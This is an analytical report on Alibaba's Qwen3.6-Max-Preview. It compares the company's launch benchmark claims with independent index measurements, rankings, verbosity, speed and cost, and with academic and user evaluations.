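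Alibaba's claim was therefore narrower than it sounded. At least three models had higher published scores on both SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. The best support for the claim is SkillsBench, where Qwen3.6-Max-Preview led Claude Opus 4.5 by more than the difference in tasks can explain, though that comparison also omits newer rivals. A fairer test would run all the models in the same harness, as Artificial Analysis did.

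### Progress over Qwen3.6-Plus

The comparison with Plus avoids most of these problems. Alibaba tested both models, probably with the same tasks and settings, and had no obvious reason to make Plus look bad because it was still selling that model. The launch table is therefore most useful for estimating how much a customer might gain by switching from Plus to Max-Preview.

The largest gain was on SkillsBench, where Max-Preview solved about eight more of the 78 tasks than Plus, a gain of about 10 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it gained 3.8 points, or three to four tasks. Language models don't produce the same answer every time, so some of these gains could be luck. If Alibaba averaged five runs for each model, luck would typically change the difference by no more than about 3.2 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.6 on SkillsBench. The SkillsBench gain is well above that range. The Terminal-Bench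 gain is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

Alibaba claimed top scores on six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, but didn't list SWE-bench Pro among the main improvements. This suggests that Max-Preview improved little on Plus there. On NL2Repo, which tests whether a model can build a whole software project from a written description, Alibaba advertised a gain of 5.0 points but didn't claim the top score, so one of the rivals it chose for comparison presumably did better. The most likely one is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 43.2 in the model card for Alibaba's 27B model, seven points above the 27B model itself.

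Sources disagree on the size of the SciCode gain. The current post on Alibaba Cloud's website gives 6.3 points, but Zhitong Finance gave 10.8 in a launch-day report that follows the announcement almost line by line. Build Fast with AI gave 10.8 the next day. So did Claw Times, which took its numbers from BigGo Finance. Rowe was still using that figure later in the month.

Zhitong's other six figures match Alibaba's exactly, so a general copying error is unlikely. Alibaba probably published 10.8 first and later changed it, or its Chinese and English announcements differed from the start. It doesn't appear to have explained the difference. The company may have found a mistake in one of the scores, retested a model, or switched between counting steps and counting whole problems. The safer figure is 6.3, because Alibaba still publishes it.

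SciCode shows the largest improvement of all if the gain is 10.8 points, but it falls behind SkillsBench if the gain is 6.3. Build Fast with AI used the higher figure and called it the number that mattered most, a sign that the model "genuinely understands complex domains". Several articles repeat that figure, but they probably all rely on the same announcement rather than confirming it independently.

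Alibaba reported smaller gains outside coding. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge in 285 subjects, from medicine to agriculture, the gain was 2.3 points. The test has more than 26,000 questions, so if Alibaba used the full set, the gain amounts to about 600 more correct answers and is much less likely to be due to luck than the gain on Terminal-Bench. On QwenChineseBench, which carries Alibaba's Qwen name and which the company lists under world knowledge, the gain was 5.3 points.

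Qwen3.6-Max-Preview gained 2.8 points on ToolcallFormatIFBench, which measures whether a model requests tools in the required format. Even rare formatting errors matter because an agent may request a tool a hundred times in one job. If 1% of requests have a missing bracket or a misspelled field, about 63% of such jobs will contain at least one error. Some harnesses let the model try again, while others stop. Alibaba's post doesn't include the number of tests in this benchmark, so it is hard to know how reliable the improvement is.

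Max-Preview's gains over Plus may not justify its higher price. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it failed 34.6% of the time, about a tenth less often than Plus, which failed 38.4% of the time. In Singapore, it cost 2.6 times as much as Plus for the same number of tokens, or about 2.4 times as much per task solved. A developer with good automatic tests could run Plus twice, keep whichever result passed and still pay less than for one attempt with Max-Preview.

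That calculation won't suit every job, because two attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason and many tasks have no automatic test to show which result is right. The higher price would have been easier to justify for work like the tasks in SkillsBench, where Max-Preview had about 18% fewer failures than Plus, or for work where one failure takes up an engineer's afternoon.

The closed flagship can also be compared with the open 27B model, using Alibaba's card for the latter. Alibaba probably used the same settings for both, since it published the two tables so close together.

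| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.3 | 53.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| SkillsBench | 55.6 | 48.2 |
| QwenWebBench | 1558 | 1487 |

Max-Preview was better on all four, by between 3.8 and 7.4 points on the first three. Its rating on QwenWebBench implies that it would win about 60% of comparisons with 27B. The gap is not enormous, considering that 27B is small enough that Willison ran a compressed version himself.

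Claude Opus 4.5 was also a low bar on three of the six benchmarks where Alibaba advertised its flagship's top score. Alibaba's free, open 27B model matched Claude on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and beat it on SkillsBench and QwenClawBench.

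## Artificial Analysis's measurements of quality and verbosity

Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.6-Max-Preview using the same tests, settings and agent software that it used for other companies' models. This avoids the main weakness of Alibaba's launch table, for which the company picked the rivals and ran most of the tests itself. Max-Preview scored 51.8 out of 100 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, usually rounded to 52. At least six models scored higher at the time.

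Artificial Analysis measures the quality, speed and price of AI models and publishes much of the data on its website. It sells subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and advertises "AI Launch Support", which gives developers test results and independent validation when they release a model, so the companies it grades are also potential customers. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis. None of this gives Artificial Analysis an obvious reason to favour Alibaba over its rivals.

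### How ten tests became one number

Max-Preview's score of 52 was high for version 4.0 of the index, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026. The best models had come close to the maximum score on some of the older tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, got 96.7% on the competition mathematics test AIME 2025. For version 4.0, Artificial Analysis replaced that test and two others with three harder ones, and VentureBeat reported that the top score fell from 73 to about 50.

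The ten tests fall into four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total. In *Qwen* (2026), the website Design for Online reproduces seven of Max-Preview's ten results. The site also has Qwen3.6-Plus's results on the same seven tests.

| Group | Test | Task | Max-Preview | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce office work such as documents and spreadsheets | – | – |
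| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a simulated customer fix a phone problem | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete difficult jobs by typing commands | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Coding | SciCode | Write code for scientific calculations | 46.9 | 40.7 |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 28.9 | 25.7 |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 88.8 | 88.2 |
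| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve unpublished research problems in physics | – | – |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without inventing answers | – | – |
| General | AA-LCR | Reason about long documents | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| **Index** | | | **51.8** | **50** |

Most of these scores are the percentage of attempts that succeeded. GDPval-AA uses head-to-head comparisons because there is no single correct spreadsheet or slide deck. Another AI model compares two models' work on the same job and picks a winner. Artificial Analysis turns the wins and losses into a chess-style rating, which it converts for use in the index.

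Tests within a group don't all count equally. Design for Online lists a Coding Index of 44.9 for Max-Preview, which is the average of the two coding scores if Terminal-Bench Hard counts twice: (2 × 43.9 + 46.9) / 3. Coding counts for a quarter of the total, so it contributed 11.2 of the model's 51.8 points. The other three groups contributed 40.6, so Max-Preview averaged about 54 on them.

An average like this can hide large differences. A model could lose 10 points on Terminal-Bench Hard, gain 20 on SciCode and keep the same index score, although a company that wanted an agent to manage its servers would be worse off.

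Design for Online also calls Max-Preview's agentic scores "world-class" and lists an Agentic Index of 69.9. That number is the plain average of the model's scores on Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, and the same calculation gives the 70.8 listed for Plus. It leaves out GDPval-AA, the office-work test, and gives half its weight to τ²-Bench Telecom, a phone-support test that leading models had almost mastered.

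All these results are for the model with thinking turned on. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models use as many output tokens as their developers permit, so a customer who set a tight thinking budget might have got worse answers than those scored for the index.

### A check on Alibaba's claims

The two columns of scores also provide an outside check on the improvement over Plus that Alibaba advertised. On SciCode, Artificial Analysis measured a gain of 6.2 points, and Alibaba's website gives 6.3. The 10.8-point gain reported in many launch-week articles therefore looks even more like an early mistake, or at least a different way of counting. SciCode makes up a third of the coding group and a twelfth of the index, so it accounts for about half a point of Max-Preview's overall lead of roughly 1.8 points.

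Artificial Analysis found no improvement from Plus to Max-Preview on Terminal-Bench Hard, although Alibaba had reported a gain of 3.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Artificial Analysis gave each model three attempts at each of 44 tasks, and both scores work out to 58 successes in 132 attempts. A 3.8-point improvement would have added only five successes, which bad luck could easily cancel out. Both companies used the Terminus 2 harness, but Artificial Analysis stopped an attempt after 100 steps or a million input tokens, while Alibaba allowed three hours. Max-Preview may have been better than Plus mainly at tasks that exceeded Artificial Analysis's limits, or it may have been hardly better at all.

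On τ²-Bench Telecom, Max-Preview did slightly worse than Plus, with about six fewer successes in 342 attempts. An older Alibaba model, Qwen3 235B, plays the customer. Any advantage this gives Qwen models is limited because the score depends on whether the simulated phone works at the end, not on the customer model's judgment.

Max-Preview tied with Plus on AA-LCR and scored 3.2 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. The independent results suggest a small improvement over Plus, mostly in scientific code and hard factual questions. They give little reason to pay 2.6 times as much per token for ordinary agentic coding.

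### Facts and invented answers

AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions in many technical fields. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives more wrong answers than correct ones scores lower than one that declines every question.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which appears to be the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* explains it as wrong answers divided by all answers, but the article gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which would add up to more than 100%. If the rate covers only the 46% of questions that Gemini failed to get right, then it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives roughly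 its reported score of 13.

Design for Online omits Max-Preview's result on this test, but the Max models before and after it scored very differently. Artificial Analysis's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) gives Qwen3-Max-Thinking a score of −34. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that four months later Qwen3.7-Max scored 14, with a hallucination rate of 23%. These figures imply that Qwen3.7-Max answered about 30% of the questions correctly and 16% wrongly, and declined 54%.

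Much of this improvement came from Qwen3.7-Max declining to answer more often. Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Qwen3.7-Max, China's latest top model*, reports that accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points as refusals rose. If the comparison was with Max-Preview, the model's immediate predecessor, then Max-Preview answered about 38% of the questions correctly but probably also gave many more wrong answers than Qwen3.7-Max. The technology publication i-SCOOP argued in its review of Qwen3.7-Max that such a gain is useful but partly a change in behaviour, and that readers should not mistake it for better reasoning. A lawyer looking up a case would still prefer the newer model, since a false citation can do more harm than no citation.

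### Second, third, fourth or seventh?

Max-Preview ranked seventh at best among all models on the index, although some accounts of the launch ranked it second, behind Meta's Muse Spark, and others ranked it third. At least six models scored higher than its 51.8. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both have 57 on version 4.0 in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the leaderboard from May 31, and Kimi K2.6 has 54. Muse Spark scored 52.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were also ahead, because both beat Muse Spark when Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta's model 52 in early April.

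Max-Preview's second-place ranking probably covers only models in its price range. Artificial Analysis compares a closed model only with models in the same range: under $0.15 per million tokens, $0.15 to $1, or over $1. It calculates each model's price as an average of the input and output prices, weighted three to one toward input. For Max-Preview that comes to about $2.93, well inside the top range.

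Models with no recorded price, however, seem to have been placed in the lowest price range. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.6 Plus* (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis's data from April 8, lists Plus at $0 and compares it with a price tier whose median index score was only 13. Muse Spark had no price because it had no public API. Design for Online's *Muse Spark* (2026) calls it "free to use" while noting that pricing data is unavailable. Alibaba was still opening the Max-Preview API in launch week, so its price was probably missing too. Among these three models, all apparently treated as free, Muse Spark ranks first, Max-Preview second and Plus third.

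The origin of the third-place ranking is less clear. It may come from a comparison that leaves out Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in which only Kimi K2.6 and Muse Spark are ahead.

Another ranking, from the blog nnewstech (2026), puts the model in a tie for fourth with Muse Spark and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and sixth in coding. The three models tie because their scores all round to 52. A tie for fourth leaves only three models ahead, so the ranking must have left out Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6. A chart of selected current models could easily have lacked both, since Anthropic had just replaced Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 was brand new.

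| Models counted in April 2026 | Ahead of Max-Preview | Its place |
|---|---|---|
| All, each at its best setting | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Muse Spark | 7th at best |
| Selected models, rounded scores | Three models | Joint 4th |
| None from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | Kimi K2.6, Muse Spark | 3rd |
| Models listed without a price | Muse Spark | 2nd |
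| Chinese models | Kimi K2.6 | 2nd |

Max-Preview scored very close to the models ranked near it. Terminal-Bench Hard makes up a sixth of the index, so about four more successes in its 132 attempts would have moved Max-Preview past Muse Spark. The five-point gap to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is much harder to attribute to chance.

Max-Preview soon fell further in the ranking, and by the end of May every model in the top ten had at least 54 points. The list from lmlearning.cn has 201 entries, partly because it counts the same model separately at different reasoning settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 takes three of the first six places, which is why *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* could rank Alibaba's next model seventh on the full list or fifth if GPT-5.5 counts once.

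Design for Online ranks Max-Preview 19th of 525 using its own score, which takes price into account and deducts four points for "regional accessibility".

### Was the model unusually verbose?

Verbosity here means the number of output tokens, including reasoning, that a model produces while completing the whole index. Artificial Analysis gave every model the same questions, so totals from the same version of the index are comparable.

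| Model | Score on version 4.0 | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 57 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 56.6 | 97 |
| Muse Spark | 52 | 58 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 89 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 167 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 40 | 86 |

Artificial Analysis now shows no token count for Max-Preview. Its predecessor, its cheaper sibling and its successor each used between 86 and 100 million tokens, and Max-Preview's total was probably similar. At its standard price, that much output would cost between $670 and $780.

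The Qwen models used about three to four times as many tokens as normal, depending on which published baseline is used. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* compares the successor's 97 million tokens with an average of 35 million, while *Qwen3.7-Max, China's latest top model* gives 24 million for typical models. Dataconomy gives a median of 23 million for the price tier that contained Plus.

However, those averages cover many small or cheap models and can include models that don't reason. Among the strongest models of the spring, Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million tokens and GPT-5.4 used 120 million, each more than any Qwen model in the table. Muse Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are better evidence that Qwen is verbose, since each matched or beat Plus with little more than half the tokens.

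Later data for Qwen3.7-Max shows how much the comparison group matters. In autumn 2026, on a newer version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.7 Max* lists 120 million tokens, about one and a half times the median of 81 million for models in the same price range, and calls the model only "somewhat" verbose. The older comparisons had suggested three or four times the median.

Reviewers complained about verbosity mostly in later models. i-SCOOP listed it as a caveat to Qwen3.7-Max's good score, and *Qwen3.7-Max, China's latest top model* criticized that model's "noticeable latency". *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that Qwen3.8-Max used more tokens than its rivals, which raised its cost per task despite a low price per token. Max-Preview was slower than Qwen3.7-Max, so the complaint about latency probably applied to it even more.

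### What a long answer cost

Design for Online, using Artificial Analysis's data, gives Max-Preview's speed as 34.4 tokens a second, 222nd of the 244 models it ranks. At that speed, a 10,000-token response takes 4 minutes and 51 seconds, and it costs just under $0.08.

Reasoning made up 79 million of the 86 million tokens that Qwen3-Max-Thinking produced for the index, or about 92%. If Max-Preview divided that response in the same way, the user would wait nearly four and a half minutes for the reasoning to finish, then receive an 800-token answer over the next 23 seconds. The reasoning would account for about seven cents of the eight-cent cost.

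The next table shows how long it would take, at several speeds, to generate this response and the output of the earlier example agent, which makes 20 calls with 2,000 output tokens each. The times exclude the delay before the first token and the time the agent spends running commands.

| Speed, in tokens a second | 10,000-token response | 20-call session |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (best live speed on Design for Online) | 6 min 40 s | 26 min 40 s |
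| 34.4 (Max-Preview) | 4 min 51 s | 19 min 23 s |
| 85 (median for Qwen3.7-Max's price range) | 1 min 58 s | 7 min 51 s |
| 208 (Qwen3.7-Max at launch) | 48 s | 3 min 12 s |

Qwen3.7-Max was six times as fast, and its output cost slightly less. For people who had to wait for answers, the added speed was probably a bigger improvement than the five extra points on the index.

Slow output could also interfere with caching. An explicit cache expired after five minutes without use, and Max-Preview generated about 10,300 tokens in that time. If the five minutes began when a request arrived, a long stretch of reasoning could outlast the cache, and the customer would have to pay to store the same text again.

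Long reasoning can still be worth the money. Suppose another 10,000 reasoning tokens raise the chance of fixing a bug by two percentage points. The tokens cost about $0.08, so they pay for themselves if a failed attempt costs more than $3.90. But they take about five minutes to generate. If a programmer who earns $60 an hour waits for them, that time costs almost $5, and a failure would have to cost about $250 to justify the expense. The extra reasoning may therefore be worthwhile in a job that runs overnight but not when someone is waiting for the result.

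The figure of two percentage points is only an illustration, but extra reasoning does seem to bring diminishing returns. On lmlearning.cn's list, GPT-5.5 scores 57 at its medium setting, 59 at high and 60 at extra high. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 55 at both listed settings. These scores are averages over very different tasks, and extra reasoning may help much more with a hard physics problem than with a request to rename a file. For simple jobs, a Max-Preview customer could turn thinking off or set a low thinking budget.

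Alibaba's own models are a less clear example. A preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking used 30 million tokens and scored 32, while the finished model used 86 million and scored 40. Alibaba had changed the model between the two versions, so the eight-point gain can't be attributed entirely to the extra reasoning.

### Why the same model later scored 28

In October 2026 the Spanish version of the model's page, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3.6 Max Preview*, gave Max-Preview an estimated 28 points, about half its April score. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced much of the test.

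In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1, which gave more weight to agentic work. It removed IFBench, which no longer separated the best models, and replaced the phone-support test with a harder one about banking. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond for much the same reason as IFBench. Max-Preview's three highest known scores were on the three tests it removed.

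The replacements are much harder. In GDP.pdf, for instance, models answer questions about long professional documents and get credit only if an answer meets all of the grader's criteria. The best model in September met them all on 33.2% of tasks. Text-only models such as Max-Preview have a further handicap, because Artificial Analysis supplies page images only to models that can process them.

Artificial Analysis also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or solutions, to 40% of the index. Developers can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, but this is harder when the questions or solutions are private. Some of the fall in scores could therefore be because the questions were less familiar, as well as harder.

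The score of 28 probably belongs to version 4.3.2, used from September to October. On that version, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives Muse Spark an estimated 31, down from 52. The company marks both figures as estimates, so they are less reliable than the measured scores from April.

Scores from one version cannbe converted to another by a fixed formula. Between versions 4.0 and 4.1, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by five points, from 61 to 56, but the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Kimi K2.6 each fell by 11. The Qwen models' scores are therefore comparable only within a column.

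| Model | Version 4.0 | August 2026 | Autumn 2026, probably version 4.3.2 | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 40 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 51.8 | – | 28 (estimated) | – |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 56.6 | 47 | 29 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | – | 58 | – | – |
| Qwen4-Max | – | – | – | 43 |

Qwen4-Max's lower score of 43 on version 5.0.1 cannot be compared with the version 4.0 scores of Qwen3.7-Max (56.6) and Max-Preview, because the two versions have no test in common in the same form. Qwen3.7-Max's 4.8-point lead over Max-Preview is a fair comparison, since both scores are from version 4.0. Its one-point lead in the autumn is weaker evidence, because only one of the two scores was measured.

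Equal scores can also reflect different performance if they come from different versions of the index. In August, Willison (2026) marvelled in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* at what such a small model could do. Max-Preview had also scored 52 in April, but on an easier version, so the small model's result was better.

On the Spanish page, Artificial Analysis also describes Max-Preview's score of 28 as well above average, against a median of 12 for comparable models. By then the page no longer listed a price for the model, which seems to have distorted the comparison again, as it probably had in launch week. At its actual price, Max-Preview belonged in the same range as Qwen3.7-Max, where the median was 28. By autumn, then, Alibaba's former flagship was average for its price.

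## Academic tests and users' reports

Two research papers from 2026 give results for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. On questions of Chinese law, it tied for first with Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's older Qwen3-Max. On a test of difficult grammar in 30 languages, it and many other models did about as well as random guessing. Neither paper covers agentic coding, the main use Alibaba advertised for the model.

### Chinese legal questions

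*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 649 legal questions in Chinese. Most of its nine authors work at Tsinghua University, but two work at Alibaba Group, so the study is not wholly independent of the company.

The benchmark has 473 requests for legal advice, which the team selected mainly from more than 50,000 real queries, and 176 questions in the style of China's judicial examination. The models wrote free-form answers. In one exam question, a courier mistakenly leaves a package containing a flying disc worth 2,000 yuan at Qian's door. Qian opens it, thinking it is his, then refuses to give it back when the courier returns. The models had to say whether Qian committed fraud.

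Legal experts wrote a rubric for each question, a set of criteria each worth between −10 and 10 points. On the flying disc question, an answer earns 7 points for clearly saying that Qian did not commit fraud and 8 for explaining that he at first believed the package was his. It earns 5 for raising the separate crime of unlawful appropriation and 4 for treating the opening and the refusal as two stages. It loses 5 points if it calls the refusal fraud.

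A judge model checks the answer against each criterion separately. It doesn't give an overall mark, which would leave more room for stylistic bias. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the largest possible sum. On the criteria above, an answer that only rejected fraud and explained Qian's mistake would get 15 of 24 points, or 62.5%.

Max-Preview averaged 75.12%, just behind Kimi K2.6 at 75.21% and ahead of Qwen3-Max at 74.35%. Chen and colleagues estimated that the difference between the first two was between 1.06 points in Max-Preview's favour and 1.25 in Kimi's, and found no statistically significant difference among the top three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.18% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.43%, though there were stronger American models at the time. The results may not apply to other countries' law.

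### Changing the judge

The main judge was Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B, which might favour a larger model from the same family. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with three other judges.

| Judge | Max-Preview | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3-Max | Max-Preview's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75.12 | 75.21 | 74.35 | 2nd |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.57 | 73.17 | 72.05 | 1st |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.40 | 67.84 | 64.64 | 2nd |
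| GPT-5 | 71.85 | 72.29 | 71.59 | 2nd |

Alibaba's judge put Kimi first, so there is no sign that it improved Max-Preview's rank. Kimi gave itself a lead of 1.44 points, the largest in the table. That could be favouritism, or a stricter reading of the criteria may have suited Kimi's answers, since Kimi graded all three models, including itself, more strictly than the other judges did.

The choice of judge changed Max-Preview's score by almost nine points but its rank by only one place. A score of 75% therefore means that this judge, applying these criteria, awarded about three quarters of the points, not that three quarters of the legal advice was right. The judges' rankings of all 18 models agreed closely, but most of that agreement is easy to achieve because some models scored below 20% and others above 70%. The top two are so close that the way a judge scores can decide which comes first.

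The team also asked three legal experts to grade six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on about 79% of the criteria. With about 19 criteria per question, many of its errors should cancel out. But if it consistently misreads one kind of argument, it will score models that often use that argument too high or too low.

Alibaba's models also helped to select the questions, and using a different judge can't correct for that. Chen and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models of different sizes on each question and flagged those where a smaller model beat a larger one or the scores were too close together. They repaired faulty criteria and removed questions that still separated the models poorly. This is a sensible way to find bad questions, but it may have left a set on which large Qwen models do particularly well.

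### A small gain over Qwen3-Max

Max-Preview beat Qwen3-Max under all four judges, by 0.26 to 1.76 points. All four graded the same test, so their agreement is weaker evidence than matching results from four separate tests would be.

The newer model's advantage came entirely from requests for advice, where it led by 1.3 to 2.8 points, depending on the judge. On exam questions, the older model, Qwen3-Max, led by 0.6 to 3.0 points. The overall result therefore depends partly on the mix of questions. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen3-Max would have scored higher overall if the two kinds of question had counted equally.

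Chen and colleagues also report results for 117 hard questions, on which no model reached 75%. Max-Preview came first with 51.30%, against 48.91% for Kimi and 46.92% for Qwen3-Max. Its 4.4-point lead over Qwen3-Max is large enough to account for its whole lead on the benchmark, since the published averages imply that both models scored about 80.4% on the other 532 questions.

This is the study's best evidence that Max-Preview was an improvement, and it suggests that customers would notice the difference mainly on difficult cases. Chen and colleagues chose these 117 questions after seeing the scores and don't give a margin of error, so the result would be more convincing if the model had repeated it on a new set of hard questions.

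The older Qwen3-Max did much better than Max-Preview on criteria for ethics and safety, which penalise unsafe, unlawful or overconfident advice, scoring 69.64% against 59.82%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 72.74%, and Kimi scored only 42.55%. There is only about one such criterion per request for advice, so these scores are less certain than the overall ones. Still, a firm planning to offer Max-Preview to the public would have had reason to check how readily it warned people about risks.

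### Grammar in 30 languages

The second study, *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), comes from TrainAI, part of the translation company RWS. It tested 53 models, many of them at more than one reasoning setting. In the grammar task, a model is given one sentence and answers yes or no to whether it contains a mistake. The task has 100 sentences per language, half of them correct.

Professional linguists wrote the sentences to be hard for language models. A sentence qualified only if it fooled at least two of five models, none of them from Alibaba. In one Finnish example, "We were supposed to go to Thailand", the word for Thailand has the wrong ending. The mistake disappears in an English translation, so a model can catch it only by applying the Finnish rule.

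Scores range from −1 for getting every sentence wrong to 1 for getting every sentence right, and guessing scores 0. Max-Preview scored −0.11 in its basic configuration and 0.02 with reasoning effort set to high. For a model that marks about half the sentences as containing a mistake, those scores correspond to roughly 45% and 51% correct answers.

| Model | Basic configuration | High reasoning effort |
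|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.07 | 0.18 |

The best score was only 0.36, from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Burkert and colleagues advise against ranking models whose scores are less than 0.05 apart, and the gap between Max-Preview and GPT-5.4 at high effort is about that size. Qwen3.7-Max was clearly better than Max-Preview at high effort but not in the basic setting.

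A score below zero mostly reflects how the linguists chose the sentences. They kept the ones that other models got wrong, so a model with the same weaknesses will get more than half of them wrong. When Burkert and colleagues tested some models on more ordinary mistakes, the scores rose to between 0.68 and 0.94. Max-Preview's result is therefore a reason not to rely on it to catch subtle errors in a contract or a translation, but it is little guide to how well the model would correct an everyday email.

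In the study's other task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three judge models compare the result with the original. Higher reasoning effort improved Max-Preview's translations, as it did for every other model the team tried it on.

Temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words, also affected Max-Preview's translations. In a check on six languages, they scored 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale at the default temperature than at zero, where a model almost always picks the most likely word. Max-Preview was the only one of five models whose scores at the two settings differed too much for the team to treat them as equivalent. A developer using it to translate documents could probably have improved the results slightly by setting the temperature to zero.

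### Crowd votes

Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a request, sees two anonymous answers side by side and picks the better one, as Alibaba Cloud describes in its post on the earlier Qwen3.5-Max-Preview. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Voters choose their own requests, so the ratings reflect what people ask, but few voters will check a long calculation or run the code before choosing.

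The catalogue LM Market Cap lists an Arena rating of 1460 for Max-Preview, but this is weak evidence because it gives neither the number of votes nor the date. If the figure is right, it shows no progress over Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, for which Alibaba reported 1464. A four-point difference means the older model would win about 50.6% of direct comparisons. Even with 3,000 votes, the margin of error on a single rating would be about 12 points either way, so the two models are indistinguishable.

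LM Market Cap also ranks Max-Preview 131st of 422 models in coding, although it has no coding benchmark results for it. Its overall score combines the Arena rating with price, release date, context window and other listed features, so a newer or cheaper model can rank higher in coding without writing better code.

Alibaba also reported that Qwen3.5-Max-Preview ranked sixth in the world "without style control", and wrongly described that list as independent of the style of the answers. Style control is Arena's adjustment for features such as length and formatting, so long, neatly formatted answers have a greater advantage on the list without it.

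The cheaper Qwen3.6-Plus has a better-documented result, which is easy to mistake for one about Max-Preview. Arena's announcement, reposted as *Qwen3.6 Plus lands at #7 in Code Arena*, gives Plus a rating of 1476 for coding and 36th place for text.

### Studies that used other Qwen3.6 models

Several other studies from 2026 include a Qwen3.6 model other than Max-Preview. In *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction*, students at Peking University wrote 256 research questions in the humanities and social sciences and tried them on 13 systems that search the web. The Alibaba model tested was Qwen3.6-Plus. The systems passed about 17% of the questions on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed about 58%.

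The open 27B model also appears in the results of *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), a paper on telling human writing from AI writing. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested it and seven other models in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. They gave the models a list of facts and rules and asked whether a certain statement followed from them. Most of the models did little better than chance once the proof needed more than ten steps.

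Such results can't replace a test of Max-Preview. It beat the 27B model on coding in Alibaba's own tests, but there is no reason to expect the same gap on logic puzzles or in detecting AI writing.

### What users reported

The launch thread on Hacker News drew a few dozen comments within a day. Many were about the price or the rival models Alibaba chose for comparison, and some people comparing models said they had not tried Qwen. Three commenters gave useful accounts of their own work with it.

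The most enthusiastic commenter was building a path tracer, a program that produces realistic images by simulating how light travels through a scene, and used Claude, Gemini, GLM and Qwen to check the mathematics and code. The commenter said that Qwen's advice had always been correct and practical, while Claude and Gemini had given wrong or misleading advice several times and were now hardly used.

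Mistakes in path-tracing code are easy to miss. To save time, a path tracer follows more rays in the directions that contribute most light, then divides each ray's contribution by the probability of having chosen it. If that probability is slightly wrong, the program still runs and the image still looks plausible, but parts of it are too bright or too dark. A model that reliably catches such errors is valuable to the few people who need it. None of the coding benchmarks in Alibaba's launch table was designed to measure this ability.

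A second commenter found Qwen much better than Claude Opus on single functions and sometimes better on security work. Over a whole project, the commenter found Qwen more useful for writing individual functions than for working on its own. Their main worry about long sessions was the cost when caching failed. Failed caching can explain a high bill, but it shouldn't make the answers worse, because the model receives the same text either way.

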